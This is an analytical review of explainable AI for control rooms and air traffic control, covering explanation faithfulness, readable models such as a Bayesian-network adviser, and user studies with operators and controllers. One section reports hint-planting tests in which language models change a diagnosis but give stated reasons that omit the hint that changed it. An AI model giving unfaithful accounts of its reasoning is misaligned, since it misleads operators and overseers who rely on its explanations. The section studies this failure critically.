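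An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computed, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. Control room operators can easily confuse the two because they can judge only whether an explanation fits what they know about the plant. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook adds that operators, unlike designers, often do not distinguish the model from the method that explains it. An operator may therefore blame a good model for a bad explanation, or trust a bad model because its explanation sounds right.

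*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with nearly 50 authors, argues that this problem is inherent in the approach. If a simpler second model represented the first one completely, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The paper recommends that experts test and verify the outputs instead.

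This argument goes too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In the invented leak example, the shares of 0.50 and 0.30 are calculated exactly from the model's outputs, but they don't show that pressure and flow reinforce each other. The practical concern remains, because an operator cannot tell from the display how much is missing or whether it matters in this case.

Researchers can test faithfulness by removing the readings that an explanation ranks highest and checking how much the model's performance falls. Shin and colleagues tested three methods this way on the same model, replacing up to ten readings with their normal values and adding up the model's performance over the ten steps. A lower total means the readings ranked highest mattered more to the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 9.38. Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the network's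 later layers, scored 9.60. Saliency mapping, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each reading, scored 9.96.

The methods must have ranked the readings differently, because identical rankings would have produced identical scores. An operator with a saliency map would have seen ten readings whose removal hardly affected the model's performance. If a total of 10 means no loss, as the ten steps suggest, removing even the best method's choices reduced performance by only about 6 per cent on average. The model probably drew on many readings that carry similar information, in which case no list of ten could fully explain its diagnosis.

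In this test, replacing one reading with its normal value during a fault can create a combination of readings that never occurs in a plant. Performance may drop partly because the model handles such combinations badly. The test is still far better evidence than an engineer's opinion that a heat map looks reasonable.

When two methods disagree, either may be wrong, or they may be describing different things. SHAP's shares and a counterfactual could both be accurate even if one points to the pressure and the other to the water level. An operator in an emergency has no time to work out why they disagree. The plant should choose one method beforehand, test it on its own model, and teach crews what its explanations mean.

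### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which makes its explanations the easiest to read and probably the easiest to believe. Afroogh and colleagues call these self-explanations. The model generates them like any other text, by producing words likely to follow the words so far. Nothing in that process requires the stated reasons to match the calculation that led to the answer. This is true even if the reasons come before the answer, although they can then influence it.

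Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation matches what led to its answer by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model diagnoses a pipe break from a list of readings, but changes its diagnosis to a tube leak when given the same list with a note that the shift supervisor suspects one. If it justifies the new diagnosis only by the water level, it has left out the note that changed its answer. In published tests of this kind, models have often failed to mention the hint.

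Such a test can expose an unfaithful explanation but cannot prove that one is faithful. It covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant, and a model that mentions the supervisor's note may still leave out something else that influenced its output. This kind of influence is also a realistic danger in a control room, where an operator who tells the model what they suspect may get their own opinion back with technical reasons attached and mistake it for independent support.

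Unfaithful reasons, like a colleague's rationalisation, can still be useful if they contain claims the operator can check, such as a rising water level in steam generator B. However, a matching gauge reading confirms only the level, and the operator should not treat the diagnosis as more reliable merely because the explanation contained a true statement.

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system that avoids part of the problem by separating the diagnosis from the wording. PRO-AID, Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic tool, finds the fault by comparing plant data with physics-based models of the equipment. A language model then explains the result to the operator. The reasons come from a calculation that engineers can inspect and compare with the explanation. The language model may still misstate the result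 or add something that PRO-AID never found, but these errors are much easier to test for than a hidden reason.

### Looking inside nuclear language models

Research on a model's internal mechanisms does not rely on what the model writes about itself. In the experiment on reactor questions described earlier, Lee also read the language model's answers to work out what each of the six units did. With one unit switched off, the model gave a nonsensical answer about when to move from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines. Lee concluded that this unit handles procedural logic.

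The evidence for such a specific role is weak. Switching off that unit had no statistically significant effect on the overall score, and switching off another of the six slightly raised it. The extra training had also shortened the average answer from 71 words to 23, so some of the improvement Lee was trying to trace may come from a more concise style rather than more knowledge about reactors.

In one example, the model's original answer about a station blackout, a loss of all AC power, described the steam-driven pumps that maintain the water level and the batteries needed to control them. With all six units off, the model wrote only that power is lost and the reactor will shut down, which is true but leaves out the details a crew would need.

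Lee suggests a dashboard that would show operators which groups of units are active while the model gives advice during a disturbance. The dashboard is a long way from use in a control room. The model in the experiment answered questions about documents and did not diagnose faults from plant readings. Even if the dashboard worked, operators would need to know what activity in a group of units implies about the advice, which the experiment does not establish. Lee's other suggestion seems more practical. Engineers could record the normal activity of important units when they approve a model, and investigate if that activity later changes.

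## Models built to be readable

Post-hoc explanations and research on internal mechanisms both start with a model that nobody can follow. Developers can instead build a readable model, whose calculation a trained person can follow directly. It might be a short list of if-then rules, a points score, or a formula in which a rising pressure can only push the result one way. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for such models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote mainly about courts and hospitals, but her reasoning applies to control rooms too:

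1. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the black box, whereas a readable model is its own explanation.
2. Readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
3. In high-stakes decisions, a hidden flaw or a misleading explanation can do serious harm.
4. So developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

### The evidence that readable models are accurate

Rudin is largely right about unfaithful explanations, so her argument depends mostly on whether readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data, such as tables of ages or pressures. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as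 well in data from Broward County, Florida. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison is weak evidence about large trained models.

Her work on New York's electricity network is closer to what control rooms do. Her team predicted grid failures from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried performed within 1 per cent of one another. Because they could interpret the results, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were simple. Still, predicting failures from old records differs from diagnosing a fault while the readings are changing.

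Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate models can be readable. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and if the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin acknowledges that this is a conjecture, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular plant. It also suggests another reason to want readable models, since engineers could compare several with equally good records and choose the one that agrees with the physics.

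To find a simple model, software can look for the lowest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the developer will give up to remove one rule. Suppose five rules misclassify 6 per cent of cases and forty rules misclassify 2 per cent. With λ at 0.01, the totals (error rate plus λ for each rule) are 0.11 and 0.42, so the software selects the five rules. With λ at 0.001, they are 0.065 and 0.060, so it selects the forty. This invented case involves a trade-off between readability and accuracy, and a plant might reasonably prefer forty rules if the shorter list's extra errors could lead a crew to isolate the wrong steam generator.

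A model with few inputs also has fewer that can go wrong. If each sensor independently had a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, a model that used 200 sensors would have at least one faulty input 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a model that used five. However, the smaller model may have no other reading to make up for a faulty one.

Readability is especially useful when the operator knows something the model does not. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. In a plant, an operator might know that a technician is working on a level sensor. With a readable model, the operator can check whether the model's diagnosis depends on that sensor and decide how much to discount the diagnosis.

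Rudin's example of the harm a black box can do is from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. The model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why, because the model was secret. The cause may have been bad input data, which could have produced the same error in a readable model, but outsiders would then have had a much better chance of finding the cause.

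### Sensor streams, speech and a shortage of time

Much of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of data, and she accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech. A model that processes emergency calls has to handle speech. Plant data fall between tables and speech, because each reading is a meaningful quantity but a fault may show only in how dozens of readings change together over several minutes.

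She replies that developers can make even a neural network partly readable. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. These comparisons are the actual calculation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers developed them. A similar network could compare a pressure trend with trends from past faults. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so an operator could see which past trend it had matched without knowing why it treated the two as similar.

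A list of 300 rules is readable in principle, but no operator can read it in a minute. Rudin points out that the operator may need only one of them. Suppose a model diagnoses a tube leak if any one of its 300 rules is met, and one rule is "radiation in the steam line and a rising water level". When that rule is met, the display can show it alone, because it fully justifies the diagnosis.

This works only when the model finds a fault. If it reports no tube leak, the reason is that none of the 300 conditions was met, and the full list is too long to display. This design therefore gives much less help to an operator who suspects a missed leak than to one who suspects a false alarm.

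Readable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, and someone who knows the plant has to decide what would make the model readable. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions justify this effort because a flawed model would be worse. Her argument is convincing for a nuclear plant, though she admits that many organisations lack analysts with the necessary training.

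### Accuracy in fault diagnosis

Recent work on industrial faults is less optimistic than Rudin. *A Review of Machine Learning for Cavitation Intensity Recognition* (2025), which concerns damaging vapour bubbles in equipment such as pumps, calls it a significant challenge to make models more interpretable without losing diagnostic performance. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) notes that models based on physical equations are easy to interpret but are accurate only if engineers understand the equipment well, which they often don't for complex modern systems.

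*CS-SHAP* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have claimed high accuracy for readable neural networks, but argues that the networks' restricted designs leave less room for improvement. This argument favours the post-hoc method that the paper proposes. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) warns that purely causal models may predict poorly and that black boxes may leave operators unsure what to do. It reports that combining SHAP with a map of causes improved accuracy and interpretability in tests on a standard simulated chemical plant. The fault detector still needs SHAP to explain it, so this result doesn't show how accurate a fully readable detector would be.

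These statements describe a trade-off without measuring it, and its size in plant diagnosis is still unknown. A fair test would give readable and opaque models the same readings, put equal effort into both, and compare them on faults not in the training examples. Equal effort matters because, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. Rudin adds that journals and conferences favour large improvements, which encourages researchers to tune their own methods carefully and competing ones badly.

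### A Bayesian network for a methanol tank

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built a largely readable adviser for a simulated formaldehyde plant and tested it with people. The plant includes a methanol tank with nitrogen above the liquid. As a pump draws methanol out, more nitrogen has to flow in, or the pressure falls and the tank may implode.

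The adviser uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable directly influences another. Every node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete state of the system. For a small network in which automatic control and a valve fault both influence the nitrogen flow, the calculation is:

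P(control, fault, flow) = P(control) × P(fault) × P(flow | control, fault)

In the first test scenario, automatic control is on but the nitrogen flow is low. Automatic control normally keeps the flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour, so the two observations conflict. The software measures the conflict between observations A and B as:

conflict = log [ P(A) × P(B) / P(A and B) ]

A positive result means the observations occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose that in 10,000 minutes of operation, automatic control is on for 9,000 and the flow is low for 390. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 351 minutes. If they coincide in only 90, the conflict is log(351/90), or about 1.4.

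The software then looks for a fault that would resolve the conflict. Suppose the control valve is faulty in 100 of the 10,000 minutes, and 80 of those also have automatic control on and low flow. If these three events were unrelated, they would coincide in about 3.5 minutes, so adding the fault changes the result to log(3.5/80), or about −3.1. Given automatic control and low flow, the probability of a valve fault also rises from 1 per cent to 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but an operator could follow every step of the calculation.

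Mietkiewicz and colleagues calculated many of the probabilities from physics. They based the tank pressure on the gas law:

P = M × 8.314 × 1000 × 298 / (28 × V)

M is the mass of gas in kilograms and V its volume in cubic metres. With 115 kg of gas in 100 cubic metres, the pressure is about 101,760 pascals, within the model's safe range. If the pump removes 5.5 cubic metres of methanol and no nitrogen replaces it, the pressure drops to about 96,450 pascals, in the model's most dangerous range. To fill in the probability table, the researchers took 25 values from each range of mass and volume, calculated the pressures, and counted how many fell into each pressure range.

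An outsider can check this equation and find two mistakes in the paper's description of it. The paper gives the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius, but 298 is the temperature in kelvin, about 25 degrees Celsius. It also gives 28 as the molecular mass of methanol, but 28 is the molecular mass of nitrogen. The mistakes are harmless because the equation itself is correct for nitrogen, but a similar confusion inside a large neural network would be far harder to find.

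### From a diagnosis to a recommended flow

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two additions: the decisions open to the operator, and the value or cost of each outcome. For each possible action a, the software calculates the expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

U(a, h) is the value of taking action a when the true state is h, and the sum covers every possible state. The software recommends the action with the highest total. For example, suppose losing the tank would cost $1 million. If leaving the valve alone carries a 20 per cent risk of losing it, the expected cost is $200,000. If adjusting the flow by hand reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is $1,000, and the software recommends the adjustment. The diagram predicts the pressure for each of the next ten minutes, calculating each value from the one before.

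In the first scenario, the software recommends switching off automatic control and setting the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. It gives a range because finer divisions would make the probability tables too large to compute quickly. To get a single number, the software uses a reinforcement-learning agent, an opaque model that learned by trial and error to keep the process close to its target values. The agent outputs 5.6. If it had output 9, which is outside the range, the software would have discarded that value and displayed the range.

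This is a sensible way to use an opaque model, because operators don't need to know why the agent prefers 5.6 to 5.2 if every flow between 4 and 7 is acceptable. However, the protection depends on the diagram. A wrong diagnosis could produce a wrong range, and the agent's number would then make the advice look more precise than it is.

In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply has failed, but the software first diagnoses a faulty control valve. When the conflict persists after ten seconds, it changes its diagnosis to a supply failure and recommends switching to the backup. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the software also recommends reducing the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure.

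The third scenario was a temperature-control failure elsewhere in the plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a diagram of the whole process infeasible within their project, so they built a smaller one for that scenario alone.

### Faster action, but lower situation awareness

The researchers tested the system with 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked with alarms and on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also had the adviser. The table gives each group's average time, in seconds, to switch to manual control and to make the required adjustment.

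| Scenario and action | Without adviser | With adviser | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: switch to manual | 276 | 107 | below .01 |
| 1: make the adjustment | 339 | 259 | .07 |
| 2: switch to manual | 267 | 63 | below .01 |
| 2: make the adjustment | 361 | 155 | below .01 |
| 3: switch to manual | 190 | 117 | .14 |
| 3: make the adjustment | 788 | 680 | .08 |

People with the adviser therefore started to act much sooner in two of the three scenarios, but made the adjustment significantly sooner in only one. They also reported less frustration. The paper's abstract claims that the adviser reduced cognitive workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups.

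When researchers asked questions during the scenarios, people using the adviser showed lower situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of the current state of the process and where it is heading. A questionnaire after each scenario showed no difference. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the advice, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about the situation.

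Some of this gap in awareness may come from the questions the researchers asked and when they asked them. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that people without the adviser had to say which alarm to check first and why it had gone off, while people with it had to say what the suggestion was about and whether its purpose was clear. The first question could also come as early as the second minute for people with the adviser, compared with about the sixth for those without it. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adds that people with the adviser were questioned immediately after specific actions.

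Dependence on the advice can't be the whole explanation either. Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the suggestions, and some used the suggestions only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the adviser. Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and choose when to see a suggestion. This might protect operators' awareness, but they could also lose some of the time the adviser saved.

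The researchers had built the diagrams for these three scenarios, so the experiment tested the adviser in situations it was designed to handle. The results can't show whether people with lower awareness would have noticed a wrong recommendation. Two of the researchers also worked for Hugin Expert, whose software runs the diagrams. Few participants had any experience as operators.

### A readable model that operators did not read

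The participants saw a box with the recommended actions and the suspected fault, but not the diagram itself, so the adviser was readable only to its developers.

The experiment is weak evidence of whether readability helps operators. The comparison group had no AI advice, so any difference could come from having advice at all. To isolate the effect of readability, researchers would need to give two groups identical advice, show only one of them the reasoning, and include some cases where the advice is wrong.

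Even then, a readable model would only give operators the chance to understand it. Several participants did not immediately notice the suggestion box, and people that busy are unlikely to study a diagram of probabilities. Operators could study it in training instead and learn that the software first diagnoses a faulty control valve, then switches to a supply failure only if the conflict persists. In an emergency, they could then wait ten seconds before acting on the first diagnosis.

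## Do explanations help operators decide when to follow the advice?

Some of the best evidence on explanations comes from European research projects that tested them with qualified air traffic controllers. Controllers of high-altitude traffic keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft are due to come closer than that, the controller has to resolve the conflict. The projects built systems that propose a solution, and looked at how much of the reasoning controllers wanted to see.

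### Controllers who preferred the solution alone

The ARTIMATION project compared three displays. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe testing them with 11 experts, mostly controller instructors, and 10 students about to qualify (the abstract swaps the two numbers). The simplest display showed only the proposed routes, the instructions to give and how close the aircraft would pass. The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment the controller could still act.

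The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search program that generates many sets of routes, keeps mostly the best, alters and combines them, and repeats. It does not learn from data, so this was not a test of an opaque trained model. The heat map showed routes that the search had tried, so it did not rely on a second model that could misdescribe the search.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew their own solution and filled in a questionnaire. All 11 experts said they preferred the solution alone, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six students would choose it for future use, three would choose the heat map and one would choose the storyboard.

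The explanations did not seem to help people understand why a solution had been proposed. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" averaged 4.33 for both the solution alone and the heat map and 4.22 for the storyboard in easy conflicts, and 3.44 for all three in hard ones. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays either. These averages are rough and may come from only nine people, since nearly all of them are multiples of one-ninth, which 21 complete questionnaires could not produce.

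Most participants thought the advice would be useful only for conflicts between three or more aircraft. But they found the heat map and storyboard least useful in these conflicts, because there was more to read and less time to read it. Some warned that the heat map covered important information on the radar.

The experts may have preferred the simplest display partly out of habit, since it resembled tools they already knew and they had little training with the other two. More importantly, Hurter and colleagues assessed "task performance" by asking participants whether the tool would help them work faster or more accurately, not by measuring whether they made better decisions. They also did not include deliberately wrong advice.

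### Advice in the controller's own style

The MAHALO project tested whether air traffic controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, and whether explanations make a difference. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom were included in the analysis. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: personal advice modelled on their own solutions, group advice from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice that ignored their preferences.

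Each kind of advice appeared with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the highest also added text stating the system's target distance between aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

The kind of advice affected how strongly controllers agreed with it in three of the four combinations of country and scenario, but not always in the same direction. In one Italian scenario they agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice in their own style, while in one Swedish scenario the reverse was true. One possible reason is that the personal models copied the controllers' styles poorly. The researchers had too little data to train the models, so they built each one from patterns in the controller's six solutions to the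 same conflict, and most controllers had not solved it the same way each time.

The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more explanation.

Westin and colleagues offer a sensible reason for this. A controller who learns the system's target separation can compare it with their own preference, and may then like the advice less. In one Italian scenario, the researchers compared controllers who usually left about as much space as the optimised advice with those whose habits differed more. With the full explanation, at least half of the first group left the advised separation unchanged, while the second group typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

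This analysis needs some caution. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of country and scenario allow 84 such comparisons, and about four of these would be significant by chance. The paper reports 11 significant differences, not all in the same direction.

Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should increase acceptance of good advice and reduce acceptance of bad advice, so a fall in acceptance is not necessarily a failure. Their experiment can't show whether explanations do this, because the optimised advice aimed for a separation of 7.7 nautical miles, well above the usual minimum. A controller who changed it was therefore expressing a preference rather than correcting an error.

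According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the controllers were open to using the system but less enthusiastic about basing decisions on its outputs without inspecting them first.

### Seeing the effect of a solution

The TAPAS project ran simulations with Spanish operational staff to test one system for planning air traffic the day before and another for solving conflicts as they arose. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes the simulations but does not give the number of participants.

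The planning system delayed flights on the ground so that no sector would become too busy. Its explanations came from a decision tree that imitated the main model. Staff found the explanations appropriate but thought the step-by-step detail belonged in training and certification, not daily work. They already relied on an older algorithm for allocating delays, even though it was a black box to them, because it solved the problem.

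The conflict system showed the aircraft involved, how close they would come and a ranked list of possible instructions, but it did not explain its model. Controllers generally accepted solutions that differed from their own if these solved the conflict. Most said that more information would probably not have improved their understanding in the short time available. They were more interested in seeing a solution's effect before choosing it.

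Valle and colleagues conclude that reliable solutions matter more than explanations. That is plausible, but no comparison group saw the same conflict advice with an explanation, so the conclusion rests on what controllers said.

In tests where the system failed while acting by itself, the controllers noticed the malfunction and took over in every run. This is encouraging evidence that experienced people can catch a failure without an explanation of the model, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped them catch it sooner.

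### What eight controllers said they wanted

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier projects for assuming that air traffic controllers need explanations. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. They then considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation.

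| Situation | Controllers' answers |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | All eight wanted an explanation |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | Seven of eight wanted one |
| Learning from the AI | Six of eight wanted one |
| Disagreeing with the AI | Half wanted one |
| Doubting whether to trust the AI | Five of eight found one unnecessary |
| Agreeing with the AI | Seven of eight did not need one |

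Demand for explanations was therefore strongest after the event. The controllers tended to rank safety as the most important of the 11 purposes, and reports and conversations with supervisors as the least important, but the differences were not statistically significant.

One controller explained the answers about doubt by saying that someone who distrusts the system will distrust its explanation too, even though doubt is when an explanation ought to be most useful. Another thought such a person might need a more detailed explanation to be persuaded.

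The answers about agreement point to a more serious limitation. If controllers read explanations only when they disagree with the advice, explanations can't help them notice when they and the system have made the same mistake.

Eight controllers can show that a reason for wanting or ignoring explanations exists, but not how common it is. Even if the eight were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent interval for the share of all controllers who agree would run from about 24 to 91 per cent when five of the eight agreed, from 47 to nearly 100 per cent when seven did, and from 63 to 100 per cent when all eight did. The real uncertainty is larger because the researchers recruited these controllers online. The controllers were also predicting what they would want from an imaginary system, and people often don't know what will help them until they have used it.

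### Understanding and trust are not decisions

An explanation can improve any one of four outcomes without improving the others: whether people understand the system, whether they say they trust it, whether they accept its advice when it is right, and whether they reject its advice when it is wrong. Studies of explanations often treat these outcomes as if they were the same.

The evidence that explanations help is most favourable for operators' understanding of the situation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed experiments on systems that reveal more of their workings. Some experiments found that people had better situation awareness with such systems. Others had mixed results that depended on what the system revealed and how the researchers measured awareness.

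For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in autonomous collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. It recommends giving operators insight into a system's reasoning.

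These results may be compatible with those from air traffic control. A navigator who supervises an autonomous ship has to know what the ship has detected and what it will do next, and a display can show this. A controller can already see the solution the system proposes, and has to judge whether it is a good one.

Reported trust is the easiest of the four outcomes to raise, and the least informative. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people reviewed loan applications with advice from two AIs, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with explanations that people could question. The groups averaged fewer than four people, so these figures are very uncertain. Sunny also observed that people were more accepting of the less accurate AI when they could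 follow or challenge its reasoning. If this effect is real, the explanations increased trust in advice that was more often wrong.

Some studies describe higher trust as better calibration. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four kinds of explanation with 12 cybersecurity analysts and 12 graduate students. The paper's "trust calibration" scores come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so they can't show whether anyone's trust matched the AI's reliability.

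The accuracy results are more useful. Participants classified 65 per cent of alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71 per cent with written reasons, 78 per cent with counterfactuals, and 82 per cent with a confidence bar and optional written reasons. The kind of explanation seems to matter. But nobody worked without an explanation, and the overall accuracy figures don't show how often participants accepted right advice or how often they rejected wrong advice. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

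### Why explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive

An explanation helps an operator judge advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. The useful quantity is the probability that the advice is right, given that its explanation is convincing:

P(right | convincing) = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that comes with a convincing explanation, and b is the share of wrong advice that comes with one.

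Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations are convincing for 90 per cent of right diagnoses and 80 per cent of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that a diagnosis is right from 70 to only 72 per cent. An operator who becomes almost certain after reading one will accept more wrong diagnoses as well as more right ones.

If explanations were convincing for only 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses, a convincing one would raise the probability that the diagnosis was right to 87.5 per cent. An unconvincing one would lower it to 25 per cent, giving the operator a good reason to reject the advice.

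Post-hoc methods can easily produce the less useful kind of explanation because they identify whatever supported the output, whether or not the output was correct. The filtered heat map for nuclear plants does this.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people use advice from an AI about as accurate as they are. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. These tasks had little in common with work in a control room, but the result challenged the assumption that people would use explanations to find errors.

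The results of Nguyen and colleagues' more recent experiment on cyberattacks against drones are more complicated. The earlier comparison of its three groups mainly covered cases where people first disagreed with the model. The averages also allow a rough estimate of what people did with all 20 alerts, assuming each final decision either accepted or rejected the model's verdict.

Let x be the number of right verdicts a person accepted and y the number of wrong verdicts they accepted. In the group without explanations, people agreed with 74 per cent of verdicts, so x + y = 14.8. Their decisions were correct 62 per cent of the time. Since the model was wrong about six alerts, x + (6 − y) = 12.4. Solving these gives x = 10.6 and y = 4.2. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

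| Average per person | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 14 | 10.6 (76%) | 13.0 (93%) | 13.0 (93%) |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, out of 6 | 1.8 (30%) | 1.8 (30%) | 1.2 (20%) |

Both kinds of explanation helped people accept correct verdicts but not reject wrong ones. People who used the chatbot rejected fewer wrong verdicts. The dashboard therefore helped only by reducing under-reliance, meaning that people rejected fewer correct verdicts.

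Compared with people given no explanation, the chatbot's users accepted on average 2.4 more right verdicts and 0.6 more wrong ones. They would have been better off without the chatbot if accepting a wrong verdict did more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. In a control room, that could easily be true of advice to shut off cooling to a component, but not of advice to check a valve.

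This estimate is less alarming than the earlier finding that chatbot users kept a correct judgement against wrong advice only 11 per cent of the time. If people kept 11 per cent of at most six correct judgements, they would make no more than 0.7 correct rejections each, not 1.2. Some people may have used the chatbot to find an error they had first missed, and the 11 per cent figure would not include those cases. The difference could also come from how the researchers averaged the scores of people who had few or no correct judgements that the advice contradicted.

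The chatbot still scored slightly higher on the questionnaires. People rated the usefulness of its explanations 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for the dashboard, and rated their own understanding 3.78 with the chatbot and 3.68 with the dashboard.

There is much less evidence about plant operators. Neither the work on nuclear diagnostic displays nor the methanol-tank experiment shows what effect an explanation has beyond that of the advice itself.

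### How much time an explanation takes

None of these experiments varied both the explanation and the time available, so they can't show how quickly the benefit of an explanation disappears under time pressure. In the drone study, people reviewed alerts after the event. In ARTIMATION, everyone had 30 to 60 seconds to study a display, which may be longer than a controller could spare for one conflict in a busy sector.

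Participants in Rajhans's experiment spent an average of 7.2 seconds inspecting each counterfactual and found counterfactuals the most demanding kind of explanation. An operator could spend that long on one important diagnosis, but 20 alerts would take nearly two and a half minutes, and the situation may have changed by then. Written reasons led to the fastest decisions, but the less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically.

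In Fennedy and colleagues' interviews, one controller wanted a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. Another thought explanations should come at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert, and others asked for a few keywords instead of full sentences. Explanations on request would leave the screen clear for people who don't want them, but a busy operator may not think to ask when wrong advice looks right.

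*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes software for autonomous ships that would estimate the operator's state and adjust what it explains and when. This could prevent overload, but the software might also remove an explanation when the operator needs it, and a display that changes during an emergency is harder to learn. Researchers would need to test the adaptive display against a simple, fixed one.

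### Were the explanations just bad?

Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that these experiments tested poor ones. Fennedy and colleagues make a version of this argument, pointing out that researchers usually design explanations from their own ideas of what is helpful and consult controllers only at the end. In another part of ARTIMATION, three explanation methods showed controllers which factors had led a model to predict a delayed take-off. The controllers criticised all three because the factors had little operational relevance.

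The conflict displays had similar weaknesses. A controller who has already thought of a solution mainly wants to know why the system's is better. MAHALO's text stated the intended separation but did not compare the two solutions, which Westin and colleagues suggest as the next step. ARTIMATION's storyboard showed an alternative, but the software selected it without any information about the controller's own solution.

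The reply is a persuasive criticism of these displays, but it is not evidence that better explanations would work. It also can't be refuted if its supporters treat every disappointing result as proof that the explanation was bad, so they need to say in advance what a good explanation should achieve.

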